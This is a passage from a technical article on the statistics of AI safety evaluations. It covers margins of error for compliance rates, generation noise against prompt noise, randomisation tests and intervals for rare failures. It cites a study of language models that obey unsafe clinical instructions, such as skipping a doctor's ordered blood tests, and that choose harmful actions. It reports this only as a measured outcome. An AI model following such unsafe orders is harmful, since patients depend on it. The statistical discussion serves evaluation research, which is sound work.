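| Unpaired, averaged answers | 4 | 8 |
| Paired, one answer per problem | 4 | 8 |
| Paired, averaged answers | 1–2 | 2–4 |

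Generation noise usually exceeded question noise in the paired comparisons. On MATH500, the standard error from the choice of questions was typically less than half the standard error from generation. It was about a sixth for two training runs that started from the same checkpoint and were scored on the software-engineering tasks of SWE-bench Verified. Wang attributes this to developers training language models on similar data with similar methods, which leads models of similar ability to succeed on mostly the same questions. Most of a question's effect on the two scores then cancels in the difference.

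If this holds, an evaluator can learn a good deal about a wider population by rerunning the prompts already in the pool. Averaging many answers to each prompt removes the larger part of the noise and leaves the question noise, which only more questions can reduce.

Wang also found that the total variance of a paired difference, with one answer per question, is close to p(1 − p)/N for two models that both score about p. This follows if both models have the same chance u of solving a given question, and u follows a Beta(p, 1 − p) distribution, in which most questions are either very easy or very hard. The variance of the difference on one question is then 2u(1 − u), which averages p(1 − p) across questions. Readers can use this formula to get a rough margin of error for published scores that come without one.

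The pattern has exceptions. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, generation noise was larger at a temperature of 0.8 but question noise was larger at 0.2, while the total barely changed. The rule for the total also fails on multiple-choice tests when models score near chance.

These results may not carry over to safety evaluations, because all of Wang's data come from tests with right and wrong answers. Refusals may vary less between runs. In Larsen's experiment, most of the harmful prompts got the same label in every run, and such prompts contribute almost no generation noise. Question noise could then be larger than generation noise, as it is in the running example, where the outputs never vary.

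The evidence from creative tasks is mixed. Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, asked 12 models for uses of a plastic bottle, with 10 versions of the prompt and 100 runs of each. The prompt explained 36% of the variance in how original the ideas were. But comparing models on the same prompts removes any effect that a prompt has on all models equally, so the relevant quantity is how much the prompt's effect differs between models. Those differences accounted for 12% of the variance, about the same as the 11% between runs. For the number of ideas, they accounted for 11%, compared with 34% between runs. Ten versions of one task are too few to settle how these two sources of variance compare, but the results suggest that it depends on what the evaluator scores.

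### The objection that nobody sampled the prompts

Safety prompts are rarely drawn at random from a larger population. Wu and colleagues point out that curated test suites often include adversarial and edge cases and "need not represent a superpopulation of user queries". On this view, the population in Miller's formula doesn't exist, so claims about it have no real precision.

The way people find prompts can bias the result by far more than the standard error. Suppose a red team starts with the 400 requests in the running example and keeps only the 120 that broke the baseline variant. Compliance in this pool falls from 100% to 33% with the intervention, a difference of −67 points. Miller's formula gives a standard error of 4.3 points and an interval from −75 to −58. That may be a fair summary for requests that break the baseline, but the effect on all 400 candidates is −15 points. The pool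 also leaves out all 20 requests on which the intervention backfires, because the baseline refused them all.

A larger sample doesn't fix this. Kawano, Li and Parker (2026) show this in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* using PRISM, a collection of conversations in which users rated each of the model's responses. They drew samples in which responses the user had rejected were about twice as likely to be included as others, and analysed them as if they were random. As the sample grew, the bias stayed about the same and the coverage of the 95% intervals fell well below 95%.

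Both groups instead measure performance on the evaluation set itself, which they treat as a fixed, finite population. They rely only on the evaluator's random choice of which items to run or grade. Kawano and colleagues add that this interpretation still holds when the systems and their users change, because it assumes nothing about a larger population. The approach is a sound way to measure performance on a list, but it does not answer the developer's question about new requests. *Line Goes Up?* (2025) argues that a high benchmark score means little unless there is reason to think it predicts performance on related real-world tasks, and that there is rarely such a reason.

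### The fixed-effect fallacy

The main reply dates from 1973, when the psychologist Herbert Clark warned against the "language-as-fixed-effect fallacy", which is to test people on a few words and then draw conclusions about words in general. *Can We Count on LLMs?* (Ball, Chen and Herley, 2024) retells a thought experiment that Clark took from a 1964 paper by Coleman. Suppose that people do a task equally well with nouns and with verbs. One experimenter picks some of each, tests many people, and finds that they do significantly better with the nouns. Another picks different words and finds the opposite. Both results could hold up with any number of new participants on the same words, because the error comes from the choice of words. Similarly, an evaluator who reruns the same 400 prompts a thousand times does not reduce the error that comes from the choice of prompts.

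Ball and colleagues found large effects of this kind in GPT-4, now an old model. They asked it to count how often "mango" appeared in a list of 20 items, using 500 random lists. It was right 48% of the time, with a conventional margin of error of about 4 points. When they reworded the question without changing its meaning, it was right 76% of the time. With the original wording, changing the two listed words from "mango" and "peach" to "airedale" and "aspidistra" lowered accuracy from 48% to 30%. They conclude that the usual margin of error is only a lower bound when the evaluator varies one thing and holds everything else fixed.

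*The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026) describes how psychology and linguistics moved to mixed-effects models, which treat the test items as random. Researchers in those fields hadn't drawn their items at random from a dictionary either, but they treated them as random to account for the possibility that other items might have given different results.

Wang similarly defends the population as the "equally good" questions that the evaluation could have contained instead. For a red team, these are the prompts that the same people would have written on another occasion. This population is hypothetical but not arbitrary, because the team could in principle write a new set. The prompts must still be independent. If twenty of them are rewordings of one attack, the evaluator needs a clustered standard error.

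The objection and the reply are both right, but about different errors. The figure of 2.39 points allows for chance in which prompts of a certain kind ended up in the pool, but not for the difference between prompts of that kind and the requests that users will send. An evaluator who makes any claim beyond the pool should therefore report this figure as a minimum. Leaving it out and reporting zero is reasonable only if the claim covers just the 400 prompts.

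### Evidence that would make the population less imaginary

Developers could test the sampling model by having several teams each write 400 new prompts from the same brief and having an evaluator run both variants on every batch. If the prompts behave like independent draws from one population with the running example's mix, the measured effects should have a standard deviation of about 2.4 points across batches, and the difference between two batches should have a standard error of about 3.4. If the effects had a standard deviation of 6 points, Miller's formula would understate the uncertainty by more than half. The evaluator could then use the spread between batches as the margin of error.

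A record of rejected prompts would also help. Suppose the red team keeps all 120 requests that broke the baseline and a random tenth of the other 280. The raw difference among these 148 prompts would be about −53 points. Kawano and colleagues describe the standard correction, which weights each prompt by one over its probability of selection. With a weight of 1 for the 120 and 10 for the other 28, the estimate returns to −15 on average. This correction is possible only because the team selected the 28 at random with a known probability and recorded it.

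Developers with a deployed product can sample real traffic. According to Kawano and colleagues, Pinterest uses a daily random sample to estimate how common policy-violating content is, but elsewhere conversations often reach human graders because of a complaint or an automatic flag. If harmful requests are so rare that a random sample contains few of them, the developer can sample flagged conversations more heavily and give each one less weight in the estimate. However, a sample of past traffic will not include attacks that people invent in response to the intervention.

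## Fixed prompts with outputs that vary between runs

Treating the prompts as a sample requires an assumption about how they entered the pool. A third option is to limit the claim to these prompts, which avoids that assumption. If both variants also answer every prompt, the only uncertainty left is generation noise.

### The case for counting only generation noise

The main attraction of this position is that the randomness is real, since anyone with access to the model can run it again and see the score change. The wider population of prompts, by contrast, is usually hypothetical. The probabilities also matter in their own right, because if a model complies with a harmful prompt on 30% of runs, a user who sends that prompt has a 30% chance of getting a harmful answer.

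Some lists of prompts also have no obvious population behind them. In *The Safety Operator*, Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2026) tested a one-sentence safety instruction on Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model. They used a stronger model to expand a public set of 100 pairs of harmful and harmless requests to 300 pairs. The instruction reduced compliance with harmful requests from 26.53% to 13.81%, but it also raised refusals of harmless requests from 11.59% to 19.59%. It is hard to say what population those 300 pairs represent, but we can still ask whether the instruction works on them.

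In *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation*, Ye (2026) considers the fixed list the right target when researchers report performance on a published benchmark, compare two models on the same problems or audit a fixed bank of items.

Wang thinks most evaluations are meant to measure more than performance on their specific questions, but accepts that it is enough to account for generation noise when someone cares only about those questions. Wang's examples are a driving test with published questions and a list of important open problems. A developer who checks a patch against a known list of failures is in a similar position.

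### Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy

Keller and colleagues tested 22 models on three benchmarks. They calculated intervals for both accuracy on the fixed pool, which they call benchmark accuracy, and accuracy on the wider population, which they call generalized accuracy.

The usual standard error of a sample mean is valid for generalized accuracy. For benchmark accuracy, it produces intervals that NIST calls "under-confident", meaning too wide, because they include uncertainty from sampling questions even though the questions are fixed.

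Two sets of questions with the same average score can have different amounts of generation noise. In NIST's example, a group of models averaged about 83% on each of two tasks, one about small tables of penguin data and the other about whether logical arguments are valid. The models' performance varied more between penguin questions, but they answered each penguin question more consistently from run to run. For the same number of questions and runs, the penguin task therefore has a smaller fixed-pool margin of error.

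The choice of target can also change a conclusion. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (Feng, Meng and colleagues, 2026) used 50 items to compare how strongly two AI judges' verdicts depended on the wording of their instructions. The estimated difference was −0.0125 on the paper's scale. The interval for repeated calls on the same items (−0.0207 to −0.0044) excludes zero, but the interval for a different selection of items (−0.0256 to 0.0005) includes it.

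### The variance of a repeated comparison

With generation noise, each ticket in the box carries two probabilities instead of two scores. Let p_i(1) and p_i(0) be the chances that the model complies with prompt i on a single run under the intervention and baseline variants. The average effect becomes

τ = (1/N) Σ [p_i(1) − p_i(0)]

Suppose the evaluator runs every prompt K times under each variant and takes the difference between the two overall compliance rates. A single run scores 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, so its variance is p(1 − p). If the runs are independent, the average of K runs on one prompt has variance p(1 − p)/K. Averaging over N prompts adds up these variances and divides the total by N². The two variants' runs are independent too, so their variances add:

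Var(τ̂) = [1/(N²K)] Σ [p_i(1)(1 − p_i(1)) + p_i(0)(1 − p_i(0))]

The formula has no term for differences between prompts, because the prompts' probabilities of compliance are fixed numbers. A prompt contributes nothing to the variance if the model always refuses it or always complies with it, and contributes the most if the probability of compliance is one half.

The following pool of 400 prompts has the same compliance rates as the running example, 30% and 15%, but half of its prompts have uncertain outcomes:

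| Number of prompts | Baseline p_i(0) | Intervention p_i(1) | Expected effect | Noise per prompt, both variants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.9 | 0.5 | −0.4 | 0.09 + 0.25 = 0.34 |
| 100 | 0.3 | 0.1 | −0.2 | 0.21 + 0.09 = 0.30 |
| 200 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The noise adds up to 34 + 30 = 64. With one run each, the variance is 64/400² = 0.0004, and the standard error is 2.0 percentage points.

For the wider-population target, the evaluator has to add S_τ²/N, where S_τ² is now the variance of the expected effects across prompts. Here it is 0.0276, which adds about 0.00007. These are the standard errors in percentage points:

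| Runs per prompt and variant | Fixed pool | Wider population |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 2.17 |
| 2 | 1.41 | 1.64 |
| 10 | 0.63 | 1.04 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 0.83 |

The interval for new prompts is nearly the same length as the interval for the fixed pool with one run, but 65% longer with ten, and the gap widens with further runs.

Five baseline runs would disagree on about 31% of the prompts in this pool. That is more than in Larsen's experiment, where the label changed across five random seeds for 12% to 24% of prompts, depending on the model, even at the highest temperature. Larsen also found that the instability was concentrated in certain kinds of request. For one model, 89% of 112 copyright-related prompts were unstable, meaning that fewer than 16 of 20 runs got the same label, but none of the 15 prompts about self-harm were. An evaluator could therefore expect to need more runs for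 a list full of copyright requests than for a list about self-harm.

### Estimating the noise

One run per prompt is not enough to estimate the fixed-pool variance. Suppose a model complies on 30% of 400 prompts. It might always comply on 120 of them and never on the rest, in which case the rate would not vary between runs, or it might comply 30% of the time on every prompt. The scores from a single run would look the same in both cases.

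A second run separates them. If p̂ is the observed compliance rate on one prompt over K runs, then p̂(1 − p̂) × K/(K − 1) is an unbiased estimate of p(1 − p). With two runs, this equals 0.5 when they disagree and 0 when they agree, so the estimated noise for a variant is half the share of prompts on which its two runs disagree. In the example, disagreement would average 15% for the baseline and 17% for the intervention. The estimated variance is then (0.075 + 0.085)/(400 × 2) = 0.0002, and its square root is the 1.41 points in the table.

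Some evaluators instead average the scores in each complete run and take the standard deviation of those averages. Wang shows that this can be quite inaccurate and that question-level scores give a much better estimate. With five runs, the simpler method estimates a standard deviation from only five numbers.

An evaluator with a single run per prompt can still report Miller's paired standard error, which estimates the wider-population value of 2.17 points and is conservative for the fixed pool. The excess variance is S_τ²/N, the same amount by which the Neyman estimator exceeds the true variance in a split design. In a same-prompt design, however, the evaluator can remove the excess by running each prompt twice.

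This assumes that the runs are independent. If the provider stored an answer and returned it again, repeated runs would agree too often and the evaluator would underestimate the noise. If the provider updates the model halfway through, the runs no longer share a single probability. Repeated runs also cannot reveal a grading bias that is the same in every run.

### The split design with noisy outputs

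In a split design with noisy outputs, both the assignment and the generation are random. Suppose the evaluator runs each prompt once, under its assigned variant. If the evaluator could see the probabilities themselves, the estimate would have Neyman's variance, with p_i(1) and p_i(0) in place of the fixed scores. The noise of the single runs adds to that. Let W₁ and W₀ be the averages of p(1 − p) over the pool for the two variants, and let S₁², S₀² and S_τ² now describe the probabilities. Then

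Var(τ̂) = (S₁² + W₁)/n₁ + (S₀² + W₀)/n₀ − S_τ²/N

The observed scores in the intervention group have a variance of S₁² + W₁ on average, because they differ both between prompts and by chance. The same holds for the baseline group. The Neyman estimator therefore still estimates the first two terms without bias, and on average it still overestimates the true variance by the size of the last term. But that term now measures only how much the expected effects vary between prompts.

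With 200 prompts per variant, the Neyman estimator typically gives a standard error of 4.11 points, the same as when the outputs never varied. The true standard error rises from 3.35 points to 4.03, so the estimate is only 2% too large instead of 23%.

| | Outputs never vary | Outputs vary |
|---|---|---|
| S₁² + W₁ | 0.1278 + 0 | 0.0426 + 0.0850 |
| S₀² + W₀ | 0.2105 + 0 | 0.1353 + 0.0750 |
| S_τ² | 0.2281 | 0.0276 |
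| True standard error | 3.35 | 4.03 |
| Neyman estimator | 4.11 | 4.11 |

Variation between runs weakens Neyman's complaint that the usual standard deviation is too large, because much of the apparent variation in effects between prompts can be generation noise, which is real uncertainty about τ. It also strengthens the case for giving both variants the same prompts when the tasks allow it. With a budget of 400 runs, running both variants once on each of 200 randomly chosen prompts would give a standard error of 2.95 points for the fixed pool, compared with 4.03 for splitting the prompts between the variants.

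### Pooling repeated runs

Zhou, Wen and colleagues measured how wrong an interval becomes when an evaluator counts repeated runs as separate observations (*How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, 2026). They ran 16 models on 99 recent programming problems from LeetCode, five times with each of two versions of the instructions, and LeetCode's official judge scored all 15,840 programs.

Each model has 495 results on the 99 test problems for each version of the instructions. Treating these results as independent gives an interval that is about half as wide as it should be for new problems and about twice as wide as it should be for the 99 in the test. For example, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 passed 59.6% of its runs. Its 95% interval was 8.6 percentage points wide when the runs were treated as independent, but the correct width was 18.2 points for new problems and 4.1 points for the fixed set.

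The algebra explains how one interval can be wrong in both directions. Let B be the variance of the success probabilities between problems, and let W be the average generation noise. The variance of one model's score is then:

| Method or target | Variance |
|---|---|
| Pooling all runs | (B + W)/(NK) |
| New problems | B/N + W/(NK) |
| Fixed problems | W/(NK) |

All three rows treat the noise in the same way, but pooling mishandles B, which rerunning the same problems cannot reduce. Pooling divides B by the number of runs, which makes the interval too short for new problems. The interval for the fixed problems should not include B at all, so the pooled interval is too long for them. In simulations based on three of the models, the pooled interval covered the average for new problems in only 60% to 72% of data sets, and the average for the fixed problems in nearly all of them.

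On Zhou and colleagues' leaderboard, 12 of the 15 neighbouring pairs were too close to distinguish when the intervals included variation from the choice of problems.

For the wider target, even unlimited runs can't reduce the variance below B/N, so they can reduce it by at most a factor of 1 + W/B compared with a single run. Zhou and colleagues found a median factor of 1.34 across models, which would shorten an interval by only 14%. Models usually passed a problem on all five runs or failed it on all five, so averaging had little noise to remove.

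That differs from Wang's finding that generation noise is usually the larger part, because Zhou and colleagues studied the scores of single models, while Wang studied differences between models on the same questions. Taking the difference removes much of the variation between questions but none of the generation noise. In the example with 400 prompts, the factor is 1.55 for the baseline's compliance rate and 6.8 for the effect of the intervention. Repetition is therefore more useful in a before-and-after comparison than Zhou and colleagues' figures suggest.

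Whether to buy more runs or more prompts also depends on their costs. For a single score, Zhou and colleagues find that the best number of runs per problem for the wider target is √(W c_p/(B c_g)), where c_p is the cost of a new problem and c_g the cost of one run. In a comparison, each repeat takes two runs, one per variant, and B and W refer to the difference. If writing and checking a harmful prompt costs as much as 50 runs, the best number in the example is about 12 per variant. For the fixed-pool target there are no prompts to add, so the whole budget goes to runs.

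The figures come from one coding benchmark at a low temperature of 0.3. Zhou and colleagues expect more noise at higher temperatures and on benchmarks with more problems of medium difficulty. They recommend a pilot with two or three runs per problem, mainly because one run per problem is not enough to estimate the noise.

### Questions that the average does not answer

Safety evaluators may want to know more than the average, because a user who gets a refusal can send the same request again. If an attacker tries each prompt in the example ten times, the chance of at least one harmful answer to a given prompt is 1 − (1 − p)^10. That chance averages 49% over the pool under the baseline and 41% under the intervention. The intervention halves compliance on a single attempt, but over ten attempts it lowers the attacker's chance of success by only about a sixth.

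Ye's method gives intervals for many such quantities at once, including the share of prompts on which a model complies at least half the time. The evaluator runs each prompt n times and records the share of prompts with at least one compliant answer, at least two, and so on. Any proposed distribution of the probabilities p_i implies the expected shares and how much they would vary when the prompts stay fixed. The method keeps every distribution whose expected shares are close enough to the observed ones. The interval for any quantity runs from its lowest to its highest value among these distributions.

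The margin of error for an estimate depends on whether the prompts stay fixed or are redrawn on each repeat. Suppose a model always complies with half the prompts and never with the other half. With fixed prompts, the share with at least one compliant answer is one half on every repeat. A method that assumes new prompts each time would allow for variation that can't occur. Ye fitted a distribution to real data with 128 runs per problem and found that the variance with fixed problems was typically about 6% of the variance with redrawn problems.

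Ye proves that the intervals have at least their nominal coverage for any number of prompts and runs. In simulations, a simple bootstrap, which Ye describes as the default in practice, had less than nominal coverage in 41 of 135 settings. On real data with up to 128 runs per problem, however, Ye's guarantee came with wider intervals than those of an existing method whose guarantee holds only in large samples.

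No method can put a useful upper limit on the share of prompts that a model would ever comply with. A prompt with a 1% chance of compliance gets ten refusals in ten runs about 90% of the time, so the evaluator can't distinguish it from a prompt that the model always refuses. The data give only a lower limit, which is at least as high as the share of prompts that have already received a harmful answer.

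### Choosing at random which runs to observe

Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation*, apply Neyman's reasoning to generation noise. They list the planned runs in advance, for instance five runs with specified random seeds on each of 880 coding tasks, and define the target as the average over all 4,400 results. Each result is a fixed number, whether or not anyone carries out the run. The evaluator then chooses at random which runs to carry out, and all the randomness in the analysis comes from that choice.

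In Cheng and colleagues' main design, the evaluator carries out one of the five planned runs of each task, chosen at random, and a second run of 220 randomly chosen tasks, for 1,100 runs in all. The evaluator uses the first runs to estimate the average over all planned runs. The second runs show how often two runs of the same task disagree, which limits how far the estimate can be from that average. If all five planned runs agree on every task, one run per task gives the exact average, but the evaluator cannot know that they agree without repeating some tasks.

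The resulting interval is valid for every possible set of 4,400 results. It does not require independent runs or a fixed probability for each task, so it avoids the main weakness of the p(1 − p) formula. Cheng and colleagues tested it on recorded results from LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark. With 1,100 runs, the average interval was shorter in 15 of 16 model configurations than the one from picking runs uniformly at random, with a median reduction of 31%.

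The advantage depends on low noise and short runs. When a planned run could include up to 1,000 responses, the method beat uniform sampling in only 27 of 528 conditions. The method also gives an interval for only one model's score. To compare two variants, an evaluator could calculate a 97.5% interval for each and combine their opposite endpoints, but the resulting interval, though valid, would be wide.

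The target also covers only the planned runs, whereas a safety evaluator usually wants the probability of a harmful answer on future runs. Estimating that probability requires the independence assumption again. Cheng and colleagues provide an extra margin for this step, which adds about 2 percentage points on each side with 4,400 planned runs and a 5% allowance for error. For most safety comparisons, it is simpler to run every prompt several times and use the p(1 − p) formula, while checking for stored answers and model updates.

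### A safety reminder tested on hospital cases

*Obedience to Unsafe Clinical Instructions* (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2026) tested a safety reminder on 20 language models acting as hospital staff. In each case, the model received an unsafe instruction, such as an order not to arrange the blood tests that a doctor had recommended the day before, and chose between four actions, two of them harmful. The reminder told the model to verify or escalate if any choice conflicted with policy or patient safety. The researchers presented each case with and without the reminder, under a neutral framing and six kinds of social pressure, and ran each combination ten times per model.

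One part of the study used 100 real discharge recommendations from a hospital database. The reminder reduced harmful choices from 46.6% to 24.5%, a difference of 22.1 percentage points (95% interval 21.9 to 22.2). The interval is so narrow because the researchers used a test that treats every output as independent, and the study's totals imply about 1.7 million outputs for these 100 cases.

The interval is valid for these cases, models and wordings if the runs were independent. It is probably too wide, because its width includes differences between cases that persist across runs, as if they were noise.

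The published interval is far too narrow to apply to other discharge recommendations. With 100 cases, the standard error for an estimate that covers new cases is a tenth of the standard deviation of the reminder's effect across cases. If that standard deviation is 20 points, the interval runs from about 18 to 26, more than 20 times as wide as the published one. The published interval would apply to new cases only if the standard deviation were below 0.9 points, which would mean the reminder worked almost equally well on every case. Omar and colleagues also fitted a statistical model that allowed for differences between the 20 language models, but it does not account for the choice of cases.

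The wider target is unusually easy to defend here, because the researchers drew the 100 recommendations at random from the database's adult, English-language records.

In *Safety-Oriented Benchmarking of Large Language Models in Risk-Based Management*, by contrast, Eroğlu and Eroğlu (2026) wrote 60 scenarios about abnormal cervical screening results and gave them to three models, with a plain prompt and with one that told the model to apply a named medical guideline. They ran each combination three times, for 1,080 answers in total. The guideline prompt multiplied the odds of an answer without an unsafe major error by 3.76 (95% interval 2.45 to 5.77).

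Their intervals allow for answers to the same scenario tending to agree. With the guideline prompt, 75% of DeepSeek V3.2's 180 answers (three runs of each of 60 scenarios) had no unsafe major error, and the interval was 63% to 84%. Treating the answers as independent would have given about 68% to 81%. The published interval is about as wide as one from 64 independent answers, which suggests that the three runs of a scenario nearly always agreed. If so, the interval for these 60 scenarios alone would extend only about 2 points on either side of 75%.

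But Eroğlu and Eroğlu did not draw their scenarios at random. They deliberately included many complex cases, so the 75% may not apply to ordinary patients, whatever the interval. Each study therefore published the kind of interval that would have suited the other's cases better. Readers could calculate both kinds if evaluators published the number of harmful answers and runs for every prompt under each variant.

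## Few prompts or rare failures: exact tests and explicit models

The normal approximation works well in the running example because the model complies with dozens of prompts in each group. Many safety evaluations have far fewer failures, either because they have few prompts or because the model nearly always refuses. With so few failures, even a correct variance formula can give an interval with poor coverage.

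### Four failures against none

Suppose an evaluator randomly assigns 200 prompts, 100 to each variant. The baseline variant complies with 4 and the intervention variant with none, so the estimated effect on the compliance rate is −4 percentage points. HC2 gives a standard error of 1.97 points and a 95% interval from −7.9 to −0.1. The interval excludes zero (p ≈ 0.04), so the evaluator could report a significant improvement.

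But suppose the intervention does nothing. Then four prompts in the pool break both variants, and chance has put all four in the baseline group. The probability of that is

(100/200) × (99/199) × (98/198) × (97/197) ≈ 0.061

Random assignment is equally likely to put all four in the intervention group. A 4-point difference in either direction therefore occurs in about 12% of assignments, so the exact randomisation test gives p ≈ 0.12.

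With these four prompts and no effect, the true standard error is 1.98 points, and Neyman's variance estimator is correct on average. False alarms are too frequent because the estimated effect can only be −4, −2, 0, 2 or 4 points, and an estimate of −4 or 4 falls just outside the cutoff of 1.96 standard errors, or 3.89 points. Even an evaluator who knew the true standard error would get a false alarm in 12% of assignments instead of 5%.

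### Why a group with no failures adds no variance

The robust versions, HC0 to HC3, all calculate the variance from squared residuals. If the intervention variant refuses every prompt, each score equals the group's mean of zero, so every residual is zero. HC2 and HC3 scale residuals up, but these remain zero. The estimated variance for the intervention group is therefore zero, as if its compliance rate were known to be exactly 0%, and the interval's width comes entirely from the baseline group.

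Even with no failures in a random 100 of the 200 prompts, a compliance rate of 2% in the full pool is still plausible. If 4 of the 200 prompts would make the intervention variant comply, a random 100 would include none of them about 6% of the time. For a very large population of prompts, the corresponding upper limit is about 3%.

The next table gives the exact coverage of the nominal 95% interval over all assignments of 200 prompts to two equal groups. In the middle column, the intervention has no effect on any prompt's outcome, and in the last column it prevents every failure that occurs under the baseline.

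| Prompts that break the baseline | Coverage if the intervention does nothing | Coverage if it fixes them all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 50.0% |
| 2 | 100% | 75.1% |
| 3 | 100% | 87.7% |
| 4 | 87.9% | 93.9% |
| 5 | 94.1% | 97.0% |
| 6 | 97.1% | 89.4% |
| 7 | 98.6% | 94.1% |
| 8 | 93.5% | 96.8% |

Suppose only two prompts fail without the intervention, and the intervention fixes both. A quarter of assignments put both prompts in the intervention group. The evaluator then sees no failures and reports an effect of zero with a margin of error of zero. Coverage rises and falls as the number of failing prompts increases, because failure counts are whole numbers.

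### Simulations with small benchmarks

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, measured how badly intervals based on the central limit theorem (CLT) perform on small benchmarks. For a single model, they drew 100 true success rates at random between 0 and 1. For each rate, they simulated 200 sets of scores at each benchmark size (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions).

With 100 questions, the nominal 95% interval had 92.5% coverage. A direct calculation for the same set-up gives coverage of about 87% with 30 questions, 77% with 10 and 50% with 3. With 3 questions, half of all simulated models get everything right or everything wrong, and the interval then has no width.

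The bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the observed scores, did no better. Resampling 100 refusals always gives 100 refusals, so the estimated uncertainty is also zero. Bowyer and colleagues found similar failures when they compared two models, whether the models answered the same questions or different ones.

The simulations drew each score independently and measured coverage of the success rate behind the scores, which is the wider-population target. They involved no fixed pool or random assignment, so the coverage figures don't carry over to Neyman's setting, although the table for 200 prompts shows the same two problems there. Neither problem affects the fixed-pool target in a same-prompt design with outputs that never vary.

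The simulations may also understate the problem for safety work. Their success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so few simulated models fail as rarely as a well-trained model complies with harmful requests. Bowyer and colleagues also ran simulations at fixed success rates, but the highest was 95%. If a model fails on 1% of a large population of prompts, 100 random prompts include no failures 37% of the time, so the usual interval contains the model's true failure rate at most 63% of the time.

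### Intervals that still work at zero

For one model's score, Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian one. The Wilson interval contains every rate p that satisfies

|p̂ − p| ≤ 1.96 √[p(1 − p)/n]

where p̂ is the observed rate. The usual interval has p̂ in place of p under the root, which is why it collapses when p̂ is zero. With no failures in 100 prompts, the Wilson interval runs from 0 to 3.7%.

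The Bayesian interval starts from a prior distribution, which describes how plausible each failure rate is before the evaluator sees any data. Bowyer and colleagues use a uniform prior, in which all rates are equally plausible. After k failures in n prompts, the updated (posterior) distribution is Beta(1 + k, 1 + n − k). To compare two variants, the evaluator draws many pairs of rates, one from each posterior, and takes the middle 95% of the differences as the interval.

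In the rare-failure example, this gives an interval from −9.1 to +0.2 points and a 97% posterior probability that the intervention lowers the failure rate. Newcombe's hybrid score interval, which combines two Wilson intervals, gives −9.8 to +0.4 points. Bowyer and colleagues consider Newcombe's interval better than the usual one but harder to find in standard software.

*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) compared many interval methods on samples of up to 100 items. For yes/no scores paired by prompt, Bonett and Price's simpler adjusted interval had better worst-case coverage than Bowyer and colleagues' earlier Bayesian method. No bootstrap method reached nominal coverage on these scores, even with 100 items.

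Bonett and Price adjust the interval by adding one to the number of prompts the intervention fixes, one to the number it breaks, and two to the total number of prompts. Suppose both variants answer the same 100 prompts, and the intervention fixes four and breaks none. Miller's paired formula gives an interval of −7.9 to −0.1 percentage points for the change in failure rate in the wider population, while the adjusted interval is −8.6 to +0.7.

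### Fisher's randomisation test

The exact test in the example comes from the statistician Ronald Fisher. It tests the "sharp" null hypothesis that Y_i(1) = Y_i(0) for every prompt, meaning that each prompt would get the same score under either variant. If that is true, the evaluator knows both scores for every prompt and can calculate the estimate for every possible assignment. The p-value is the share of assignments that give an estimate at least as far from zero as the observed one.

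The test doesn't require a normal approximation or prompts sampled from a wider population, and its false-alarm rate under the sharp null never exceeds the nominal level. With yes/no scores, the evaluator also doesn't need to choose a test statistic, because Ding proves that all of them are equivalent to the difference in means.

A small p-value from an exact test shows only that the intervention changed the outcome of at least one prompt. It doesn't give a margin of error for the average effect. The test also has little power when failures are rare. With 100 prompts per variant, five failures against none gives p ≈ 0.06, so if one variant has no failures, the other must have at least six for the difference to be significant at the 5% level.

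### The Fisher–Neyman paradox

In the example, Neyman's method rejects a zero average effect, but Fisher's test doesn't reject the sharp null hypothesis of no effect on any prompt. This looks illogical because the sharp null implies a zero average effect, so evidence against a zero average should also be evidence against the sharp null.

Ding shows that the same thing happens in larger experiments. In one simulation with 100 units in two equal groups, Neyman's test rejected in 512 of 1,000 assignments and Fisher's in 497. Neyman's test rejected whenever Fisher's did. In another simulation, 70 of the 100 units got a treatment that made outcomes more variable, and Neyman's test rejected 70 times and Fisher's 8 times.

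The reason is that the two tests use different variances. Under the sharp null all the scores belong to one group, so Fisher's variance also includes the gap between the two groups' means. In a large pool the difference is approximately

V̂_Fisher − V̂_Neyman ≈ (1/n₀ − 1/n₁)(S₁² − S₀²) + τ²/N

The first term vanishes when the groups are equal in size, and the second is usually small. In the running example, Fisher's test uses a standard error of 4.18 points and Neyman's uses 4.11. If the group sizes differ, the first term can have either sign, and Fisher's test may then reject too often when the average effect is zero but individual effects are not. Ding shows that this over-rejection can't happen with yes/no scores in a large pool, because two variants with the same compliance rate also have the same variance.

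Failing to reject a hypothesis doesn't show that it is true, so the paradox is not a contradiction. Two tests applied to the same data can differ in their power to detect an effect.

Ding's explanation accounts for little of the disagreement in the rare-failure example. A normal approximation to Fisher's test gives p ≈ 0.044, close to Neyman's 0.042. Nearly all of the remaining gap, from 0.044 to the exact test's 0.12, comes from replacing the normal curve with an exact count of assignments. The evaluator should therefore trust the exact test here and not treat Neyman's smaller p-value as a sign of greater power.

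### Corrections based on the t distribution

For small samples, analysts often replace 1.96 with a larger multiplier from Student's t distribution to allow for error in the estimated variance. With 30 observations the multiplier is 2.05. In the example it is 1.98, and the interval still runs from −7.9 to −0.1 with either HC2 or HC3.

The t correction can't help much, because it multiplies a standard error that leaves out the intervention group. The theory behind it also assumes that the estimated variance is independent of the mean, but with yes/no scores the mean determines the variance. When Bowyer and colleagues tried t-based intervals for the difference between two models, coverage improved, but in very small samples the intervals were more than 100 points wide. For graded scores with few ties, the t correction is more reasonable and has little downside.

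### Exact intervals for the fixed pool

With yes/no scores, an evaluator can compute an interval with guaranteed coverage. Each group is a random sample of the pool, so the hypergeometric distribution, which describes drawing without replacement, gives the plausible totals for the number of failures in the whole pool. If the baseline fails on 4 of its 100 prompts, a 97.5% interval for the number of prompts in the pool on which it would fail is 4 to 17. If the intervention fails on none of its 100 prompts, the corresponding interval is 0 to 6. Together, the two intervals both contain the true totals in at least 95% of random assignments.

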